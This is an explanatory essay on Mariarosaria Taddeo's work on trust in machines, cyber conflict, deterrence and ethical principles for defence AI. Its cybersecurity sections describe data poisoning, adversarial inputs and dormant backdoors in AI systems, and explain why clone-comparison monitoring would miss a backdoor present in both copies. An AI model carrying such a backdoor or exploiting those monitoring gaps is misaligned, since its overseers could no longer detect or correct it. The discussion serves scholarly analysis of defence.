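# Mariarosaria Taddeo on the ethics of AI in defence and national security

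## Who is Mariarosaria Taddeo, and what does she mean by trusting a machine?

Mariarosaria Taddeo is an Italian philosopher who works on the ethics of digital technology, especially its use in war, cyber conflict and national security. She is Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for studying the internet and society. From her doctoral work to her 2024 book on AI in defence, she has explored what happens when people delegate a task to a machine and how much control they should keep afterwards.

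### Career, posts and funding

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo* page outlines her career. She took a master's degree in philosophy at Bari, with a thesis on the symbol grounding problem (how symbols inside a computer could have meaning). Her doctorate at Padua was on trust in distributed artificial systems, which are networks of programs that divide tasks among themselves. She then held a fellowship on information warfare at the University of Hertfordshire and another on cybersecurity and ethics at Warwick. She came to Oxford as a researcher in 2016, became associate professor in 2020 and received the title of professor in 2023. Since 2016 she has been editor-in-chief of *Minds and Machines*, a journal on the philosophy of computing and AI.

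Taddeo has close ties to the British defence establishment, which her Oxford profile discloses. From 2021 to 2025 she was Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The post was funded through a scheme run by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Dstl also funded her Oxford project on AI in defence, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, and she has sat on the ministry's ethics advisory panel since 2021. A speaker biography from the European Internet Forum also lists a project on cyber conflict for NATO's cyber defence centre. Her Oxford profile lists board seats at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the investment firm United Ventures, and an advisory role at the company Clearbox.AI.

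The ministry whose use of AI she assesses has paid for a good part of the assessment. That doesn't make her arguments wrong, but it may well affect which questions get asked. When the Oxford Internet Institute announced her fellowship in *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020), it said her guidelines would help move AI and data science from the laboratory into working military applications. Someone who thought some of those applications should never be used would have written a different brief.

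### Just war theory and levels of abstraction

Taddeo draws on just war theory throughout her defence work. This tradition sets moral conditions for going to war and for conduct in war. To go to war, a state needs, among other things, a just cause and no peaceful options left. In war, the principle of distinction forbids soldiers to target civilians, necessity limits them to the force that their military aim requires, and proportionality rules out attacks whose harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The tradition also includes the doctrine of double effect, under which an act with a harmful side effect can be permissible if the person acting foresees the harm but does not intend it, does not use it as a means, and has a weighty enough reason. On this view, bombing an arms factory knowing that some neighbours will die is morally different from bombing the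 neighbours to frighten the rest. The University of Oxford's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo* page lists distinction, necessity and double effect among the principles she applies to autonomous weapons.

The method of levels of abstraction comes from Luciano Floridi, Taddeo's most frequent co-author. An "observable" is a variable with a defined set of possible values, and a level of abstraction is a collection of observables chosen to analyse a system. A mechanic might describe a drone by its battery charge and motor speed, while a lawyer would describe it by who launched it and why. Neither description is more real than the other, but each is useless for the other's purposes. The method matters for ethics because two systems can be identical at one level and quite different at another. For example, the same image-recognition code can sort spare parts or pick out targets.

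### Can a machine's symbols mean anything?

Taddeo's first topic was the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. A computer manipulates symbols by their shape. People know what the symbols stand for, but the computer seems to have only more symbols to go on, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) reviewed eight proposed solutions, and all eight failed a strict test called the "zero semantic commitment condition". A solution fails this test if it builds meanings into the machine beforehand or if someone who already understands the meanings supplies them from outside.

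Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi (2007) offered their own answer in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. They imagine a small robot with light sensors that moves around a laboratory. The robot consists of two machines. One acts and senses, and every dark spot it meets puts it into the same internal state. The other works on those internal states and attaches a symbol to each. The symbol's first meaning is the state itself, so nobody has supplied a meaning from outside, and the robot's goals play no part.

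Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, replies that this solution cannot meet its own test. If a symbol means something, one can use it wrongly, and using it wrongly requires some standard of success. If the robot has goals, something has supplied that standard. If it has no goals, it is no better off than a sunflower turning to the light, which also changes its internal state in step with its surroundings and means nothing by it. This looks like a serious problem for the 2007 proposal, which itself uses the sunflower as an example of behaviour that needs no meaning.

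### Trust as a property of a relation

Taddeo's theory of trust concerns e-trust, which is trust that arises in digital environments, and it does not rely on meaning at all. She starts with the simplest case she could find, programs dealing with other programs. These "artificial agents" have no feelings, and their designers know the criteria the agents use to select partners.

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), Taddeo argues that trust is a property of a relation such as purchasing, and describes how the purchase happens. She writes this as T(P(A, B, g)), meaning that A purchases good g from B and the purchasing has the property T. Most earlier accounts treated trust itself as a relation between two parties, in which A trusts B. Taddeo objects that this makes trust far too general, because a buyer on eBay who simply trusts a seller would also trust the seller to be a good lawyer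 or a good astronaut. In her account, trust saves A effort because A doesn't have to do B's part of the job or watch B do it. She has treated delegation without supervision as the mark of trust in everything she has written on the subject since.

Trustworthiness justifies leaving an agent unsupervised. For artificial agents, it is the number of successful actions divided by the total number of actions toward the same kind of goal. The trustor compares this ratio with a threshold, which must be above the average performance in the system and high enough that delegating is better than doing the job alone. An agent with no record cannot be trusted yet, though it can still do business. Taddeo compares this to Crusoe and Friday, who deal with each other first and come to trust each other later. The record needn't come from dealings with the same partner, so a shared reputation system can support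 trust even in a one-off transaction.

A buying program, for example, might have two possible sellers. Seller B has completed 96 of its last 100 comparable sales, and seller C has completed 80. The average is 88%, and the buyer would manage 85% if it did everything itself, so a threshold of 90% satisfies both conditions. Only B passes. Checking B would take 10% of the buyer's available time and energy, while a deal with C would take 70%. Taddeo converts the share of resources used (x) into a level of trust (y) with the formula y = (1 − 2x)³. For B that gives 0.8³, or 0.512. For C it gives (−0.4)³, or −0.064, which counts as mild distrust. She also allows other odd powers, with higher ones representing friendlier surroundings.

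| Share of resources spent on checking | Trust level, power 3 | Trust level, power 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.064 | −0.010 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

Taddeo stipulates the formula rather than deriving it from data, and any falling curve from 1 to −1 would have made the same point. She writes that a higher power means less trust for the same spending, but the table shows that this is true only when spending is below 50%. Above that, a higher power brings the result closer to neutral. A bigger worry is that the formula measures how little the buyer checks, but not why. A buyer that skips the checks because it has run out of time gets the same score as one that skips them because the seller's record is excellent.

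Taddeo loosens the definition to cover human beings. The trustor now only has to *consider* the trustee trustworthy, and the relation only has to be "advantageous" in some way. Her example is a gullible man who picks a bank without checking anything because he would rather not think about his bills. His advantage is not having to think about them. But people also trust swindlers, and it is hard to see what advantage remains for someone who has lost their money to one.

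### From trust to reliance

In 2010 Taddeo was fairly hopeful about trust in machines. Her examples included military robots, which she hoped people would soon trust to tell enemy fighters from civilians. She was more wary in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), a short piece in the journal she edits. There she warns of a "trust and forget" dynamic, in which people delegate to a technology that works, stop noticing it, and remember it only when something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

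Taddeo recognises that nobody can supervise every run of every algorithm, and that a society that tried would lose the benefit of using them. Yet without any supervision, people's rights are at risk. Warning messages can help in particular products, but she wants general norms: transparency about how institutions use these systems, meaningful human oversight, and rules on who is liable. The call for oversight is in tension with her own definition of trust as delegation without supervision, because "correct" trust with oversight is then not quite trust.

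In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) argue that only reliance, rather than trust, is justified for AI that defends computer networks. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating it with some control, including the power to stop it.

Their reason is that attackers can subvert the AI itself. Attackers may corrupt the data from which it learns. In one experiment, introducing 8% of bad data into a system that set drug doses changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. They may also exploit how a system classifies its inputs, as researchers did when they built a model turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. Or they may plant a backdoor, a hidden association that changes the system's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears.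 Such attacks are hard to spot, since a skilled attacker needs only a small change in behaviour. Testing in advance can't rule them out, because there are far too many possible altered inputs to check.

The 2010 theory treats trustworthiness as a record of past success. A system with a dormant backdoor has a perfect record until the backdoor is activated, so its record cannot usefully predict its behaviour, and trust has no foundation. This argument is persuasive where there is a determined enemy, but it does not automatically apply to a program that recommends films. It is also less obviously about AI in particular, since a planted human agent can have a spotless record too, which is why intelligence services vet and monitor their staff.

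Taddeo and colleagues make three recommendations. Suppliers should develop models in house, and should collect, check and store the training data themselves. They should train the system against another AI that attacks it. After release, they should monitor it constantly by running a clone under controlled conditions and raising an alert when the two diverge. Taddeo and colleagues concede that smaller firms may only be able to afford part of this, but insist on all of it for national security and defence. They were criticising the many official standards then being prepared in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, which aimed to make users trust AI.

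Google and Facebook helped fund the research programme that supported Taddeo and Floridi. McCutcheon worked at Dstl, which helped pay for the workshop behind the paper. The paper's advice on in-house development goes against the interests of companies that sell AI development as a cloud service, so it is hard to read the paper as a favour to Google.

### Does the argument hold for the AI of 2026?

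The diagnosis holds up well. The remedies less so.

The paper dealt with fairly specialised systems for classifying and detecting. The prominent systems of 2026 are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can write, program and operate other software. They give a further reason for keeping control, which applies even when there is no attacker. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare the claims a reader takes from a model's answer with the claims an ideally informed person could draw from reliable material. The answer is sound if the informed person could draw every claim in it from that material. Any other claim is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. For example, if reliable sources give the date a bridge opened but not who opened it, an answer that adds "by the mayor" is unsound, even if the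 mayor did open it.

Floridi and colleagues argue that such failures are intrinsic to language models, because the models have access to the world only through text whose meaning people have already supplied. The models get round the symbol grounding problem without solving it. Floridi and colleagues therefore advise verifying what the models produce. Their support is not independent, since Floridi co-wrote the 2019 paper. Failures can also be intrinsic without being frequent, and the framework gives no error rate for working out how much checking a task needs.

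Others dispute the premise about meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that even without a body or a camera, language models can have the relations to the world that make their internal states about it. Even if this is right, the case for reliance in cybersecurity still holds, because a system whose symbols are meaningful can still contain a backdoor.

The recommendations have aged worse. A supplier can develop a language model in house, but it can hardly collect and validate every page of training text when much of it comes from the open internet, where attackers can also publish. Taddeo and colleagues thought that a well-built system could run with a divergence threshold of 0%, so that any difference from its clone would trigger an alert. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two healthy copies will often answer the same question differently and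 set off constant false alerts. A clone also won't reveal a backdoor that existed before the copy was made, because the same trigger will make both copies misbehave in the same way. A workable version would have to compare the effects of the answers rather than their wording, and someone would have to decide how much difference to allow. Suppliers also replace their models often, so a good record may belong to a model that is no longer in use.

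### Objections to her account of trust

Durante (2010), in *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, considers the view that trust needs a human relationship, so only reliance applies to artificial agents. If that is right, Taddeo's early theory describes reliance rather than trust. The law and technology scholar Helen Nissenbaum had raised a related doubt in 2001, that people online do not trust each other because they never meet and feel less moral pressure. Taddeo answers that a good record can take the place of personal contact.

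*Keep Trusting* defends talk of trustworthy AI, arguing that trust in machines and trust between people are separate notions with a shared core. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network that includes people, not to the artefact alone. Their view does not fit easily with a success ratio assigned to a single program, but it fits fairly well with the norms on oversight and liability that Taddeo called for in 2017.

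Taddeo's disagreement with policymakers is partly about wording. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI list human oversight among their requirements, so "trustworthy" there means something close to what Taddeo calls "reliable". She worries that users who hear "trustworthy" may stop checking the system.

The harder objection is that checking takes time and effort. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes trust much as Taddeo does, as a relaxing of checks, and points out that people who questioned every tool each time they used it would barely be able to act. A clone could do the constant monitoring, but then somebody has to check the clone or trust it. Taddeo's work gives no general rule for where the checking should stop. In *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she asks again what measures would let people rely on AI where trust is unjustified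 but the benefits are real. That question is as much about the effort those measures require as about what trust means.

### Civilian digital ethics

Taddeo has also helped to shape digital ethics, the study of moral problems raised by data, algorithms and the practices built on them. She and Floridi set out that three-part division in "What is data ethics?" (2016). The same year, with Brent Mittelstadt, Patrick Allo, Sandra Wachter and Floridi, she published a widely used map of the ethics of algorithms, which sorts the problems into types such as inscrutable evidence, unfair outcomes and difficulty tracing responsibility for harm. With Floridi she wrote "How AI can be a force for good" (2018) and studied the moral responsibilities of online service providers. With larger groups she worked on AI for social good, digital well-being, and the balance between AI's help with climate change and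 its own emissions. In a co-authored chapter on COVID-19 tracking and tracing, she considers when such systems are ethical as well as legal. She brought several of these ideas to her work on defence: that an act can be lawful and still wrong, that a system should be judged by the purpose it serves, and that responsibility must be traceable to somebody. She also brought the idea of delegation under control, which is harder to apply when the delegated task is an attack.

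## How should states limit cyber conflict and competition over AI?

A state can disrupt another country's banks or erase its public records without using physical force. Just war theory developed around killing and physical destruction, so it is unclear what it allows in such cases. Taddeo first tried to extend the theory to cover them. She then turned to how states might deter cyber attacks, what rules they should agree on, and what governments want from AI.

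### What is information warfare?

In *Information Warfare* (2012), Taddeo defines information warfare as the use of information and communication technologies, within a military strategy that a state endorses, to immediately disrupt or control the enemy's resources. The agents and targets may be physical or not, and the level of violence may vary. The definition covers flooding a website with traffic, armed robots, the phones on which soldiers receive maps, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Taddeo groups these because, at a high level of abstraction, they share a disruptive purpose. The definition excludes the actions of criminals, terrorists and activists because no state endorses them.

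The definition is probably too broad to be very useful, since a map on a phone and an armed robot share few moral problems. The difficulties she then describes mostly concern cyber attacks.

One puzzle concerns the principle of last resort, which forbids war while peaceful options remain. Suppose two states are close to war, and one could end the dispute by disabling the other's networks without hurting anyone. If the attack is an act of war, the principle forbids it as a first strike, even though waiting will probably lead to bloodshed. Taddeo notes that any bloodless first strike would raise the same puzzle, with or without computers. Her example also assumes that the attack works. A real government could only predict that it would, and the attack might start the war instead.

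Taddeo thinks that treating cyber attacks as espionage would avoid the problem in only some cases, such as the British intelligence operation that replaced bomb-making instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine with cupcake recipes. When Israel bombed a site in Syria in 2007, it may have used a program to blind Syrian radar. If so, the cyber attack was part of the air strike rather than espionage.

The principle of distinction is also hard to apply, because civilians can join a cyber attack from home. A state may feel entitled to watch its whole population to find out who is fighting. That surveillance threatens privacy, but abandoning the principle would expose everyone to attack.

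### Does a database have rights?

Taddeo's answer combines just war theory with information ethics, a moral theory that Floridi developed. She sets it out in *Information Warfare and Just War Theory* (2014), and *Just information warfare* (2016), which began as a paper for a NATO cyber defence centre workshop, makes the same case. The argument has four premises:

1. Everything that exists, physical or not, can be understood as an informational entity.
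2. Every such entity has a minimal right to exist and to develop in a way that suits its nature. Other entities' rights can override it, and not all entities have equal moral value.
3. All these entities and the relations among them make up the "infosphere". Its flourishing is the ultimate good. Damage to anything in it is "entropy" (a term with no connection here to physics), and entropy is evil.
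4. An entity that causes entropy can lose its rights, and others then have a duty to remove it or stop it from doing more harm.

She derives three principles from these. States should wage information warfare only against entities that endanger or disrupt the infosphere. They should wage it to preserve the infosphere's well-being, and they should never wage it to improve that well-being. She compares this to policing, where officers prevent and stop crimes but don't use force to make a city prettier.

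The principles are meant to correct just war theory where it failed. A state may launch a cyber attack early if that prevents a conventional war, because the war would cause more entropy. When the state weighs good against harm, it must count harm to data as well as to people and buildings. It should also distinguish between malicious and harmless entities, whether they are military or civilian.

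An attack could wipe a country's land registry without injuring anyone. If harm means only casualties and physical damage, such an attack does no harm, and even a small military advantage would justify it. Taddeo rightly finds that result unacceptable, using the similar example of a database of rare historical records. On her account, wiping the registry is wrong because it has a right to exist and has not forfeited it. A server directing malware would be a legitimate target, provided that the attack removed more entropy than it caused.

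The main objection is that one can reach the same verdict without giving the registry any rights. Families who can no longer prove that they own their homes have suffered serious harm, and just war theory can account for that harm once we drop the idea that only physical harm matters. The two approaches give different verdicts only when nobody would miss the data, and then it is hard to see what is so wrong with deleting it.

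Entropy also has no unit of measurement. Taddeo ranks entities by their potential contribution to the infosphere, but a commander can't use that ranking to compare a ruined archive with a wounded civilian. Her treatment of targets is more worrying. A nurse's laptop that hackers have taken over causes entropy just as a military server does. Proportionality would limit what a state could do to the laptop, but the nurse has still lost some protection through no fault of her own. The existing law of war is more careful with people, because civilians lose their immunity only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

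Durante (2015), in *Violence, just cyber war and information*, also takes an informational approach, but stresses that cyber war involves exploitation as well as destruction. This points to a gap in the argument from entropy, because a spy who copies the registry leaves every record intact but may do its owners more harm than someone who deletes a few files.

Taddeo was right that the law had a gap. Klinger's *What Ethics Has To Do With the Regulation of Cyberwarfare* reports her objection that the Tallinn Manual neglected intangible databases and networks. NATO's cyber defence centre commissioned the manual, an expert study of how international law applies in cyberspace. Lawyers still disagree about whether data counts as an "object" that the law of war protects, and one can share her concern about this without accepting her metaphysics.

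### Why is it hard to deter cyber attacks?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. In "The Limits of Deterrence Theory in Cyberspace" (2017), Taddeo argues that theories developed for conventional and nuclear forces apply poorly in cyberspace. She restates the argument and offers an alternative in "How to Deter in Cyberspace" (2018).

A defender has to know who is attacking before it can respond. This is difficult online because attackers work in stages, borrow or steal code, and route their operations through other people's machines. Investigators can find the malware and the country it came from and still not know who sent it. The response gets weaker the longer they take.

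The defender also has to make a credible threat, which depends on its reputation. States are reluctant to disclose the attacks they suffer, especially ones they failed to stop, so opponents can't easily judge how strong a state is.

Finally, the defender needs a workable response. Taddeo considers defence useless as a deterrent, because every system has flaws that a determined attacker can eventually find, and blocking one attack rarely defeats the enemy. Retaliation might deter, but cyber weapons are hard to control. Stuxnet's makers built it for a specific configuration of equipment in Iran, but it also infected systems in Azerbaijan, Indonesia, India, Pakistan and the United States.

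Her account of attribution now looks too pessimistic. The British and American governments publicly blamed Russia for the destructive NotPetya attack within eight months of its launch in June 2017. But identifying the culprit has not been enough to deter further attacks. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and investigators later linked North Korea to WannaCry, the 2017 attack that disabled computers in Britain's National Health Service. These cases support her conclusion that the old model works badly, but weaken one of her main reasons for it.

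Taddeo proposes a different model of deterrence, made up of target identification, retaliation and demonstration. The defender identifies the attacking system, without necessarily finding the people behind it, and strikes back at that system. This won't stop the current attack from being launched, but it shows the opponent what to expect next time. In her words, deterrence must shift "from threatening to prevailing". She thought AI could already do this, and cited a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which seven AI systems looked for flaws in one another while repairing their own.

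This is hard to reconcile with her own account of how attackers hide. If attackers route operations through other people's machines, the attacking system may belong to a hospital in a neutral country. Striking it would harm a bystander, while the attacker would lose only one hijacked computer. The DARPA contest did not raise this problem, because every other system in it was a legitimate opponent. Taddeo gives no test for telling an attacker's own equipment from a hijacked machine, and without one, retaliation is hard to justify and may not deter anybody.

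Other scholars keep more of the traditional idea of deterrence. Lawson (2018), in *Deterrence in cyberspace*, agrees that defence and punishment are both difficult online but still considers deterrence valid and essential to stability. Evidence can't easily settle the matter because, as *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence* points out, successful deterrence leaves nothing to observe. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, still describe the effectiveness of deterrence as contested.

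### Rules to prevent a cyber arms race

Taddeo never thought that deterrence would be enough. Machines that respond to attacks automatically may do so disproportionately, and each side may make its systems more aggressive to keep up. In *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*, a comment in *Nature*, Taddeo and Floridi (2018) warn that this escalation could end in a physical attack. They wrote it after a UN expert group failed in 2017 to agree on how existing law applied to cyberspace. The United States wanted to build on the law of self-defence and the law of war, but Cuba, Russia and China argued that doing so would militarise cyberspace.

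The comment proposes three steps, with NATO and the European Union leading until the UN can act:

- **Legal boundaries.** States should agree on "red lines" between legitimate and illegitimate targets, and on what counts as a proportionate response. The EU's existing list of critical services, such as health, energy and water, could serve as a first list of targets to rule out.
- **Tests with allies.** Friendly states should run "sparring" exercises before they deploy any AI-based defence, and should tell each other about fatal flaws in key systems.
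- **Monitoring and enforcement.** States should agree on how to audit AI-based cyber operations and correct mistakes. A body with real power, such as the UN Security Council, should rule on breaches, with economic or political sanctions to follow.

States have adopted parts of the first step, mostly as voluntary commitments. In 2021 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China reached consensus, reaffirming a 2015 norm against damaging critical infrastructure and recognising that the law of war applies to cyber operations in armed conflict. In 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security. They have not agreed on binding red lines or on a scale of proportionate responses.

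There has been less progress on the second step. NATO's cyber defence centre runs large annual exercises, but these began before 2018, and no general rule requires allies to test AI defences together before using them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but Taddeo and Floridi wanted allied states to disclose the flaws they know about.

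The EU created a sanctions regime for cyber attacks in 2019 and used it the next year against people and organisations it linked to WannaCry and NotPetya. This is close to what the comment proposed that the EU do within its own remit, but the Security Council has not become the judge of cyber conflict.

The UN Security Council was never a promising candidate to investigate and punish cyber attacks, because Russia, China and the United States are permanent members who can veto its decisions and are among the states most likely to be accused. In *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace* (2018), Taddeo argues that the Council has the resources and coercive power for the task, and she rejects an authority led by private companies as too weak to withstand political pressure. She cites Article 26 of the UN Charter in support, but the article gives the Council the task of drafting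 plans for regulating armaments, not a power to punish, and she leaves out the words which say that these plans must go to the member states.

### Should everyone have a right to secure systems?

Much of the work of limiting cyber conflict is making systems harder to attack. Taddeo divides cybersecurity into robustness (how well a system keeps working as expected when it receives bad inputs or makes errors), resilience (how well it detects threats) and response (what it does to the attacker). In a conference talk, Taddeo (2020) explained an ethical challenge of using AI for each part. If AI checks and repairs code, human experts may lose the skill to do so. She wants pilots, for example, to be able to land a plane even when AI can do it, because AI does fail. If AI monitors a system for intruders, it may also monitor everyone else who uses it. If AI strikes back at great speed, it may escalate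 the conflict.

In *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good?* (2019), Taddeo uses the same division to decide what the public should pay for. A public good, such as street lighting, is one that people can use without using it up, and from which nobody is excluded. Robustness is at present a "club good", which also isn't used up but is available only to those who can pay. Makers of cheap connected devices save money by leaving it out. Taddeo wants governments to set standards, certify products and share the cost of testing, while companies design robust products and share information about flaws. Users would still pay something, but access to adequate security should not depend on price.

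| Part of cybersecurity | What AI can do | Danger | Treat as a public good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Find and repair a system's own flaws | Experts lose their skills | Yes |
| Resilience | Monitor networks and users for threats | Surveillance | No |
| Response | Counter-attack | Escalation | No |

She objects to including resilience because of privacy. Detection may involve scanning emails and network traffic, or recording how each person moves a mouse. She fears that calling this a public good would make surveillance sound like a public service and bias the debate about it. The dilemma from her 2012 paper, that the state protects people by watching them, recurs here in peacetime.

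The concern is reasonable, but her claim that detection and response, unlike robustness, are not essential to a system's security is hard to sustain. She argues against deterrence by defence on the grounds that every system has exploitable flaws. If so, hospitals can hardly do without a way to notice intruders. She also cites national defence as a public good, and national defence includes responding to attacks. A government could fund threat detection for everyone and still restrict what the detectors record and how long anyone may keep it.

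Economists may object to the public role itself. The Mercatus Center's *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* argues that a cost to third parties does not by itself show that the market has failed, and that naive regulation could do more harm than good. Taddeo's essay relies on the fact that attacks keep growing despite rising spending, which shows a problem but not that public standards would fix it. Legislators have nonetheless moved in her direction on robustness. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer products since 2024, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most digital products sold in the EU.

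### What do governments want from AI?

Rules against an arms race depend on what the competitors are trying to achieve. Taddeo has co-written several studies of national AI strategies. The best known is "The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" (2021), by Huw Roberts, Josh Cowls, Jessica Morley, Taddeo, Vincent Wang and Floridi.

The study draws on many policy documents and centres on the AI development plan that China's State Council issued in 2017. The plan's goals were for China to become the world leader in AI by 2030, build an industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) and take a leading role in setting ethical norms. Roberts and colleagues identify three strategic areas: international competition, economic development and social governance, which means using AI to manage society and keep order. They warn against reading the plan as a set of central orders, since local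 governments and companies pursue it in their own ways.

They find that Chinese ethical principles use many of the same terms as Western ones, including privacy and fairness, but that shared terms can hide different priorities. Privacy rules constrained companies more than they constrained the state. Their stated aim is to explain the policy background, and they leave measuring China's technical capabilities to other reports. Policy documents are weaker evidence of what a government does than of what it wants to be seen doing.

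Chinese policy has since moved from principles to binding rules. A personal data law took effect in 2021, followed by rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The data law covers government bodies but gives them wide room to process data for official duties, so the imbalance that Roberts and colleagues noticed persists. The generative AI rules require content to uphold "core socialist values", which fits their reading of AI as a tool of social governance. China has also pursued the other two aims through a 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy and a proposal for a new international AI organisation.

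Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Taddeo and Floridi compared American, EU and British reports from 2016 and concluded that they covered many ethical and economic issues but lacked a long-term political vision of a "good AI society". A 2021 comparison of the EU and the United States, also led by Roberts, found that both fell short of ethical outcomes, especially the United States. In a 2023 paper on Britain, Roberts, Taddeo and colleagues saw merit in letting existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors, but doubted that Britain could lead the world while its government was weakening checks to promote innovation.

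In a February 2025 interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, Taddeo described a global race over the previous decade to develop and use AI in defence. According to the institute's summary of her contribution to *Wired* the following month, she called common European defence capabilities a necessary step towards international stability, but one to take with care. In December 2025, she commented in *Politico* on why the EU regulates AI while the United States leaves companies free. In March 2026, as the United States and Iran were both turning to AI in military operations, she discussed its responsible use on *Channel 4 News*.

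Her support for European capabilities is in some tension with the 2018 comment. New capabilities may deter an attack, but they may also prompt rivals to build more of their own, which is how she and Floridi expected an arms race to start.

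## What principles should govern AI in defence and intelligence, and can they be applied?

Armed forces use AI to order supplies, guard their networks and sort intelligence reports as well as to fight. In 2021 very little published guidance dealt with the ethics of these non-combat uses. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) set out five principles for them in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Their co-authors were Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute and Elizabeth Edgar. McNeish and Edgar worked at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence laboratory that funded the research.

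### Three purposes, with rising demands

Taddeo and colleagues classify AI by its purpose, because people can easily repurpose the software. Sustainment and support uses include logistics, back-office work and securing the force's own networks. Adversarial and non-kinetic uses are mostly cyber operations. Adversarial and kinetic uses range from software that helps soldiers identify targets to autonomous weapons.

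An AI system must meet more ethical requirements as its purpose becomes more hostile. A system that plans deliveries must be transparent and leave people free to reject its advice. One that attacks enemy networks must also stay under meaningful human control and avoid escalating the conflict. One that uses physical force must meet all these requirements and be able to recognise a surrender and tell a fighter from a civilian who is carrying a weapon. The five principles don't cover the use of physical force, which Taddeo and her co-authors left for later work.

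The ranking works less well for systems that give advice. The authors discuss decision support under sustainment and support, and one of their examples is a system that helps officials judge within minutes whether a missile launch is a threat. Such a system doesn't attack anyone, but a false alarm could start a war, so it surely needs stricter rules than delivery planning does.

### Where the American principles fell short

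Taddeo and colleagues knew of only one defence body that had published such principles, the US Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board wanted military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They welcomed its call for reliable rather than trustworthy AI, which matches the distinction Taddeo had drawn in her work on cybersecurity, but found fault with the rest.

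For AI to be "responsible", the board required people to exercise "appropriate" judgement, but it left "appropriate" vague. It also divided responsibility among those who design and test a system, those who command its use and those who provide redress afterwards. Most failures can be traced to some design decision, so developers could end up with most of the blame, and commanders could feel less responsible for their own orders.

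For AI to be "traceable", the board required skilled staff and good records. Records can show who trained a model and on what data, but they may not explain why it failed. The board required "governable" AI to have an off switch but did not say how much human control is enough. It also proposed nothing to protect people's ability to contest an AI's decision.

The board chose the word "equitable" over "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. The authors reply that just war theory still separates just from unjust conduct, even when one side is much stronger. They are right, but they overstate their case when they add that the board considered only unfairness to the Pentagon's own personnel, since they quote the board asking for systems that minimise harm to civilians.

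### The five principles

The authors' first principle is **justified and overridable uses**. An organisation must justify both using AI and not using it, since refusing may mean losing a benefit. For support uses, it should weigh gains in speed against the loss of jobs, expertise and human autonomy. For cyber operations, it must satisfy the principles of necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, which is difficult when the damage is to data. It also needs a quick way to reverse its decision.

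**Just and transparent systems and processes** must not discriminate unduly or breach just war theory. The authors recommend ethical audits of people as well as software, models that humans can explain, and records of how each system was designed, bought and deployed. They also say that defence agencies should help to develop the systems they buy, and that independent bodies should scrutinise suppliers, in secret if necessary, and answer to the public for their assessments.

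**Human moral responsibility** means that only people can be responsible for what an AI system does. The authors offer two ways of assigning that responsibility. One, the "linear" approach, follows the chain of command, so whoever decides to use the system is responsible for its effects, including the ones nobody predicted. This is fair only if decision-makers understand the system and its risks, so they need training.

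The "radial" approach holds everyone in a network fully responsible for a harm the network produced, when nobody intended the harm and it arose from several blameless actions. It comes from Floridi and resembles strict liability in law, under which a company may have to pay for damage even if it took every precaution. The approach aims to make everyone more careful rather than to punish. But the authors expect it to work well when it affects people's reputations, and losing one's reputation is a punishment. A tester who did far more than the job required would suffer as much as one who did the minimum.

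**Meaningful human control** requires at least that someone who understands the system can switch it off in time. The American version set no such minimum. Ideally, the people in charge also have technical, legal and ethical training, so that they use real judgement when they approve something. The principle rules out "fire and forget" uses.

**Reliable AI systems** need monitoring throughout their use, as well as testing beforehand. Here the paper repeats the measures that Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi proposed for cybersecurity, including comparison with a baseline copy.

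### Applying the principles to a system that watches staff

One of the article's examples is software that detects threats by monitoring a network's users, down to their mouse movements. Suppose a base has 10,000 staff, five of whom are leaking secrets. A detector that catches four of them and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent staff will produce about 104 alerts, about 100 of which will concern innocent people.

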